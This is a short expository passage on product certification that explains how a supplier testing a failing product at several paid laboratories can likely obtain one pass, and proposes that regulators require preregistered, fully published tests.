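A private laboratory paid by the supplier is closer to a rating agency, especially if the supplier can keep a failure secret. Suppose a product that should fail has a 20% chance of passing any one laboratory's test. A supplier that tries four laboratories has a 59% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise, even if all four are honest. A regulator could prevent this by accepting a certificate only if the supplier had registered every test in advance and published all the results.
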